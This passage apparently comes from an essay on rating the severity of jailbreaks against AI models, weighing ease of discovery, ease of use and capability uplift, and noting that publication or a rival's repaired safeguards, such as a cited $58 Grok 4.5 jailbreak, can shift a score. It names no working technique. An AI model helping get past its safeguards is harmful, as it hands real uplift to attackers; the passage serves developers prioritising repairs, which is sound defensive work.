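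These scores are more defensible than the expert probabilities in the DHS bioterrorism assessment, because the rater is judging a jailbreak that already exists. Another tester can check whether it works on a second kind of attack or whether a novice can use it. Still, the two ease scores are rough forecasts of who will use the jailbreak. One that takes an expert team and a large budget scores low on both, which is reassuring about ordinary criminals. A government with those resources could still use it, so a developer that worries mainly about governments should give the ease scores less weight.

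A jailbreak's score for ease of discovery can also change overnight. One that took a researcher months of work may go from 0 to 3 if someone posts it online. A developer who put off the repair because of the low score would then be starting late, so it may be safer to set the repair schedule by the score the jailbreak would have after publication.

The baseline for capability gain changes as other models and tools improve. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone overload a website with traffic, which adds little because criminals already sell that service and other models with weaker safeguards would help too. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it makes one company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 and get the same help, a jailbreak of a better-protected model scores low on capability gain. If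 Grok's developer then repaired its safeguards, the same jailbreak of the better-protected model would become more serious, and that model's developer would need to rate it again.
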